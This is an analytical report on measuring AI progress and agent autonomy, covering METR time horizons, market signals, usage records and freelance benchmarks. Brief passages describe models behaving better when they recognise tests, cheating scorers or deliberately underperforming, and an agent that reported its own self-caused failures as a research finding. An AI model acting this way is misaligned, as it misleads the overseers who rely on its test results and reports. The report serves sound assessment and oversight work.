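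Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 13-fold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. A company that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years. Better equipment made the glut worse by letting each fibre carry many more signals.

Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after admitting to accounting fraud. That month the head of the American telecoms regulator told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value. New owners bought the cables for a fraction of their original cost, capacity became very cheap, and video services filled much of it in the following years.

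The spending was a very poor predictor of profits but a good predictor of cheap capacity. The same could happen with AI. If companies build too many data centres, the price of computing will fall, making it cheaper to run agents for long periods or to have several of them check one another's work. A financial crash could therefore lead to wider use of agents, although it would also leave less money for training new models.

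Two differences limit the comparison. Most of the new fibre lay unused in 2002, whereas in 2026 Anthropic is paying extra for computing at short notice, which suggests that chips are still scarce. Fibre also lasts for decades. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last about six years. If demand took about ten years to catch up, as it did with fibre, most of today's chips would be obsolete by then.

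### Share prices

The public can now invest in Anthropic directly. The company and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) describes as a record sale. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next morning, 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion.

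If investors pay 25 times a company's yearly profit, a $2 trillion valuation requires $80 billion in yearly profit, more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. Buyers at that price must expect enormous growth, but the price doesn't show which product they expect it to come from or how much supervision that product will need. The price is also imprecise. It rose 34% overnight with no comparable news about AI, partly because companies usually sell their first shares at a discount.

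Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with whether AI agents will work. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about whether AI spending would pay off and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a poor forecast.

### What interest rates imply

Interest rates depend on the whole economy, so they are less sensitive to the fortunes of one company. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use them in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a paper that began as an online essay in January 2023. They argue that people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the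 rate after inflation, is approximately:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues support the formula with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. In early 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%. The essay concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether beneficial or catastrophic, within 30 years.

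Expectations of explosive growth raise bond yields much less when investors think it is merely possible than when they are certain of it. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year in 20 years' time, the yield on a 30-year bond would be about 12%. If investors thought this had a 50% chance of happening, the yield would be about 5.1%, and if they thought it had a 10% chance, about 3.3%. The effect shrinks so fast because the bond is worth most in the futures where growth stays normal, so those futures dominate its price. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of an AI explosion, but a 10% chance would be hard to notice among the other things that move interest rates.

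Another objection is that few bond traders may have thought about the question, and those who expected extinction could not collect on a bet on it afterwards. Government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centres also raise rates. If most of the gains from AI went to a few rich people who saved nearly all of the money, rates might not rise much even during very fast growth. Interest rates are also weak evidence about autonomous deployment, since agents could pay invoices and alter databases unsupervised in most large companies while the economy grew at 3% a year.

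In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was closer.

In Andrews and Farboodi's economic model, the fall in yields means that investors came to expect less growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. A disappointing AI model could have caused either change, but a reassuring one could also have lowered the perceived risk of extinction. The study covers few releases, and other economic news in the same weeks also moved yields. Investors had often heard about an AI model before its release, so the fall may reflect how the model compared with the rumours more than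 what it could do.

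## METR's time horizon and other capability tests

Capability tests measure AI models directly, unlike share prices and bond yields, which reflect investors' reactions to the models. The most influential test results are the time horizons that METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates for AI agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than a person. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run for 16 hours, though people often read it that way.

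### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

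METR first hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. One slow worker affects a geometric mean less than it affects an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in the two sets that contained the longer tasks. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

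Next, AI agents attempted each task about eight times. A program scored the attempts, and METR converted the scores to success or failure. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to each agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* ÷ 4^(1/β). For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

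An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always completed could delegate much more than the average suggests, but would have to find that out by trying.

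### Why 80% matters more than 50%

If an agent fails half the time, someone has to check everything it does. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to unattended use, though many firms would need a far higher success rate. In the earlier refund example, where checking cost $2 and an error cost $50, the firm could stop checking once its agent succeeded more than 96% of the time.

METR doesn't report horizons for such high success rates, but its logistic curve can give rough estimates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. The table compares the logistic curve with a simpler model from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task.

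| Success rate needed | Longest task, logistic curve | Longest task, constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 96% | 24 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days might be reliable enough for the refund firm only on tasks that take less than an hour. That may be enough for the firm, since a refund takes a few minutes.

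The logistic curve gives meaningless results when failures must be very rare. The firm with the customer database needed an agent that failed less than once in 500,000 actions, and at that rate the curve gives a longest task of about a hundredth of a second. METR says that measuring even a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A time horizon can show that an agent is too unreliable for dangerous work, but not that it is reliable enough.

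### Checking the extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was about 50 minutes. The trend implied that a year later the best model would reach

50 minutes × 2^(12/7) ≈ 164 minutes

or about 2.7 hours. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate is nearly six times the extrapolated value, and even the bottom of the interval is three times as high.

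Kwa and colleagues also reported that the horizon had doubled every 143 days among models from 2024. A forecaster who continued that rate would have predicted 4.9 hours, which is closer but still too low.

METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which makes the comparison less exact. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the old and new calculations covered mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. But the change in tasks explains only part of the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate on the new tasks is 60 minutes, and doubling that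 every 131 days gives about seven hours after a year, still below the interval for Mythos.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold under the seven-month doubling trend. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning. That slowdown had not come by November, when METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or again tenfold a year, and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Under the seven-month trend, the best model of September 2026 would have had a time horizon of about five hours.

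Kwa and colleagues had also projected that agents would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours around April 2027, more than a year before that range begins.

Models also improved faster than forecast at solving problems without writing out intermediate steps. They usually write these steps before they answer, and developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading them. The forecast was a time horizon of over seven minutes without written steps by 2028, but models passed seven minutes in 2026.

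### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's sample of people was systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. Such an error mostly cancels out of the growth rate because it affects old and new models alike.

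The error wouldn't cancel out if METR had given its harder tasks to better workers. Those workers would finish long tasks faster than typical professionals, so METR would underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether a doubling of the time horizon always means the same amount of progress. They used the success rates of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared these estimates with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

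This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing that range, look more impressive than it was. It doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of more than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Running out of long tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, only five take a person 16 hours or more. For a model that solves nearly all the shorter ones, these five largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Solving one more or one fewer changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

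The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

In its winter *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. By April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

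Replacing the tasks takes a lot of labor and money. METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human work. Timing four people on each of 30 new tasks that take a 40-hour working week would require 4,800 hours. If half the people failed, as they did on the earlier long tasks, some tasks would have only one or two successful times. Creating the tasks also costs money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that academics were shocked in 2024 when a set of difficult science questions cost about $100,000.

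Saturation is a particular problem for safety. A developer can argue that models are not yet capable enough to be dangerous while they fail a test, but once they pass, the test can't measure how much further their abilities go. Anthropic has at times had to rely instead on the opinions of its own researchers, who said when asked that Claude could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague.

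*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduces new METR tasks, some far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So an agent that can finish a week of programming may still be poor at deciding which work is worth doing.

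### How well people forecast test scores

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released four months before the end of the year, has a horizon of a working week, at the top of Cotra's range.

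Forecasters have made larger errors over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other kinds of question, gave a 2.3% probability that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Neither forecast would have given a government much reason to prepare, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for this event are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible.

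Some forecasts from 2025 were too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that the best model might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, 3.5 times shorter. The scenario *AI 2027* also forecast too much progress. According to a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), it predicted a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from open-source software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, so models had made about half of the predicted gain.

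METR later revised GPT-5's time horizon to 214 minutes, which would reduce ryan_greenblatt's error from a factor of 3.5 to 2.2 even though the model itself did not change. A forecast about a test score is easier to resolve than one about "autonomous agents", but the forecaster still has to name the version of the test.

These examples are too few and too varied to give a base rate, but they show that people who follow AI closely have been wrong in both directions, by factors of about two to four over a year or less. An assessor should allow at least that much error in a forecast of next year's horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of four is about seven months of progress, so a large error in the predicted horizon may mean only a modest error in the date when a given horizon is reached.

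### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs depend on knowledge that isn't written down. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the staff's. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to work that someone who knows the project well could do in one to three hours.

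Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But agents improved at a similar rate on both kinds. Messiness therefore seems to delay agents' success rather than prevent it, at least within the range METR tested.

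Automatic scoring leaves out anything that a program can't check. METR found that agents' success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result, and that maintainers would have rejected many of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, so models probably improve fastest on those tasks. A horizon measured on programming tasks may be a poor guide to performance in accounting or law. METR has found that horizons grow exponentially in other fields too, but expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

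Attackers try to make agents fail in real use, but almost nobody does in the tests. The closest the tests come is five of the original tasks, which ask for code that can withstand an adversary. The tests also leave out the people around an agent. A company can make an agent less useful by withholding information or taking days to answer its questions. It can also make a mediocre agent safe to use by limiting what it can spend and keeping backups.

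Two comparisons from November 2026 suggest that these omissions are large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None did the work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of models' METR horizons with company data on real research tasks. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. The comparison is rough, because METR hadn't measured these models and Naam inferred their horizons from Epoch's index. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. If the companies'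 figures refer to staff who know the code, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. That would leave a gap of about two to seven times in OpenAI's case, which would still matter to anyone who plans to leave an agent unattended.

### Models that recognise a test

METR reports that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and choose to behave better. This most undermines tests of what a model *would* do, such as whether it would disobey an instruction. Good behavior in a hundred obvious tests is little evidence of how a model will behave in a real company. METR has considered building much more realistic simulations but isn't sure this is feasible.

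Tests of what a model can do are harder to fake upwards, because the model has to solve the problems to score well. It can still cheat by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR uses software to find suspicious attempts, and several people then review them. A model could also deliberately do badly. METR has improved its monitoring for this, since underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous for safety than overestimating it.

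### Potential and practice

These omissions make a high score a less reliable predictor of ordinary use, but a capability test measures what someone could deploy if they arranged the conditions well. A company can write clearer instructions, give the agent access to its records and choose tasks that software can check. Programming became the first big market for agents partly because much of it already meets these conditions. A criminal who uses an agent to break into computers doesn't need a manager's approval, and doesn't need a 99% success rate because they can try again after a failure.

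Tests can also understate this potential. An agent consists of a model and the software that connects it to its tools, and better software can raise the agent's score. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, its estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR's method also ignores people's failed attempts at the tasks. Counting them would increase the estimated length of the hard tasks, and ErnestScribbler calculates that this would raise horizons by 28–47%.

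A high score is therefore weak evidence that firms will stop approving each action. A low score is more informative, provided the testers gave the model good tools and it performed as well as it could. If an agent can't do a task under favourable conditions, few firms will let it do the task alone.

### Who lets the testers in

Outside testers need a company's permission to examine a model before release, and the company can attach conditions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

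Newsroom America reports that one result of METR's assessment was a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which ones depended on redacted evidence. This is much better than an assessment in which the company could also hide its redactions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

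Funding can create a similar dependence, as it did when OpenAI funded FrontierMath. An assessor who reads that a test is "independent" should find out who paid for it, who had seen the questions, and who could block publication of the result.

Access also affects which models appear on METR's chart. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public, and it lacks the staff to test every release. In August 2026 it still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would not normally appear on the chart.

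## What agents are trusted to do in practice

Companies that run AI agents can see how much freedom users give the agents, because they record when someone approves an action, interrupts the agent or lets it work alone. Few companies publish these records, and the most detailed public account covers only Anthropic's models. Surveys and trials include a wider range of work but contain less information about supervision.

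### Usage records from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of records. One contains whole Claude Code sessions. The other comes from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. It contains only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message), because Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session. To protect users' privacy, Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, classified the records.

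Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. That median hardly changed, but the longest runs grew. In autumn 2025, one run in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though this figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

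Anthropic warns against measuring this gap by comparing those 45 minutes with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take people. If an agent took 40 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours, Anthropic's records would show a 40-minute run, even if the user had let the agent do everything it could.

Approvals are a more direct measure. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust. But the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

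Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one in ten turns is 61% for experienced users and 40% for new users. Users usually interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. Many experienced users had therefore stopped approving each step but were still watching. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

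In Anthropic's API records, a person seemed to be involved in 73% of tool calls. That figure could be too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, or too low, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical.

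Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million calls. The share of agents that do something irreversible could be much higher, because the percentage counts calls rather than agents. A programming agent that edits files 200 times adds 200 calls to the sample, while an agent that makes one payment adds only one.

By August 2026, when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, users were approving 97% of its requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. The requests may have become more sensible, or people may have stopped reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A session with an approval step can therefore have little more real oversight than one without. Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests,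 but points out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

### Agents in other companies

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is the closest thing to a survey of agents in live operation. It combines answers from 306 practitioners with 20 case studies, and found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. The researchers interviewed the case-study teams for 30 to 90 minutes, using interviewers who were neutral towards the organisation concerned.

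Ten steps allows an agent little autonomy compared with a 45-minute run of Claude Code, but steps vary in size. One agent might use its ten steps to look up ten addresses and another to make ten payments. Developers also often choose the limit themselves, and may prefer a simple, predictable agent to a more capable but unpredictable one. The figure therefore describes what companies allowed in 2025 and is weak evidence of what their agents could have done.

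Official surveys reach ordinary businesses that a study of agent developers would miss. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The US Census Bureau, whose survey covers companies of every size, found that about 10% used AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from just under 4% two years earlier. Both 2025 figures are far below the 75% of organisations in Gartner's 2025 survey that were at least piloting agents, mainly because Gartner asked people in charge of software at larger organisations.

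Neither statistics office asked whether a person approves what the AI does. Their figures still put a rough upper limit on how widely agents act without approval, since a company that uses no AI can't have let an agent act on its own. The limit is only rough because employees use AI without telling their managers, and a few very large companies can run more agents than thousands of small ones.

### How well agents do real jobs

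Whether people should trust agents with more depends partly on how good the agents' work is. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI test this on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported the first results. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's guide to the test, also titled *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

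In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Newer models have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

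A client who used Fable 5 for these projects might still lose money. The projects cost an average of $600 each, and the testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt reached that cap, the 240 attempts would cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable results. The client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable ones.

Finding flaws in an agent's work takes skill. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it until its average matched the human verdicts on four older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. A firm that uses software to approve its agents' work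 could have the same problem, because a check that was accurate for last year's agent may be far too lenient for this year's.

The results don't fit the idea of a single time horizon, either. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written the instructions and collected the files. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean AI could replace whole digital professions. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested agents on its own work, which depends more on context. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models received 11 tasks, from designing graphics to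 planning research, with about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had a workspace and a Google account, and got one attempt at each task without help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The successors to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still fell short in Hong's November test.

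However, Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, the test will always make agents look unready, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over.

Small improvements in reliability could also greatly expand what Epoch can hand over to agents. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. If it meets each of them 99% of the time, it meets all ten 90% of the time.

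### When developers trusted AI too much

People can also trust AI before its performance justifies that trust. In METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. So there is reason to view surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them with some suspicion.

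METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, and programmers had better ones when it began a second trial that August. But METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Developers can also skew the results by withholding tasks. In a hypothetical case where AI saves 40% of the time on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, the true average saving is 20%. If developers keep the tasks where AI helps out of the trial, it will find no saving.

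*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes online claims that METR had found an 18% gain as a misreading. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

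The refusals are useful evidence because they show that, less than a year after a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, many didn't want to work without it. The tools had improved, but dependence on AI is a poor measure of how much it helps. These trials also didn't test whether programmers let it work unsupervised.

### Why permission lags behind ability

The cost of checking explains much of the difference between professions. Roughly:

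time saved = time to do the task − time to check the agent's work − failure rate × time to redo it

In an invented example, an agent fails 30% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, so redoing its failed work takes an average of 18 minutes per task. A programmer who can test the result in 5 minutes saves an average of 60 − 5 − 18 = 37 minutes. A lawyer who needs 45 minutes to check a contract loses 3 minutes, even though the agent is equally reliable. The lawyer saves time only by skipping the check, and then a mistake may reach the client.

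Most changes to code can be undone, so a programmer can check an agent's work after it has acted. An email to a customer or a dose of medicine has to be checked beforehand. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take considerable effort.

Liability lengthens the delay when a mistake would harm someone other than the user. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility for what the chatbot said. The sum was small, but any company that lets an agent talk to customers has to expect to be held responsible for what it tells them. People who risk only their own money can allow agents more autonomy. In Anthropic's records, agents that retrieve patients' medical records average 3.2 for autonomy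 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.7 for agents that trade cryptocurrency, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Agents also need access. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for a missing password or other permission. In a large company, the person who wants to use the agent may not have the authority to grant that access, so a capable agent can go unused until the security department has reviewed it.

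Users' reluctance to change default settings can limit or increase an agent's autonomy. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users left that setting on in most sessions. Under the new default, the same reluctance will leave many users with an agent that doesn't ask for approval.

The lag has been short in programming. Anthropic changed the default 18 months after it first released Claude Code. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the company's API records, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In other fields, the lag has not ended. ExxonMobil was still holding back one of its data agents, and agents that can draft a contract or a diagnosis still mostly work for a professional who signs the result.

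### Use that the public can't see

Public records probably miss some of the most autonomous agents. Anthropic omits any kind of task that only a few customers give its models, so a single company with an unusually independent agent would not appear. Surveys also miss agents run by criminals. The February study is ten months old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

AI companies' own staff are a larger omission. They can use new models before customers do, and they know the models' weaknesses. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At OpenAI, agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by August 2026.

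This difference will grow if companies stop releasing their best models, because customers' usage records will then cover only the weaker ones. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

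A stronger model doesn't necessarily get more freedom. OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments in August because the model seemed dangerous. Anthropic has published figures on how long its customers' agents run, what they can change, and how often someone stops them. Outsiders would need the same figures from inside AI companies to learn how much autonomy the strongest models have.

The table lists the most direct observations of autonomy in each setting. The measures differ, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean more autonomy than in another.

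| Setting | Period | Observed autonomy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with at least 250 employees | May–June 2025 | Fewer than 15% ran agents without human oversight | Gartner |
| Agents in production at many companies | 2025 | 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene | *Measuring Agents in Production* |
| Anthropic's staff using Claude Code | December 2025 | 3.3 human interventions per session, down from 5.4 in August | Anthropic |
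| Claude Code, new users | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No manual approval in about 20% of sessions | Anthropic |
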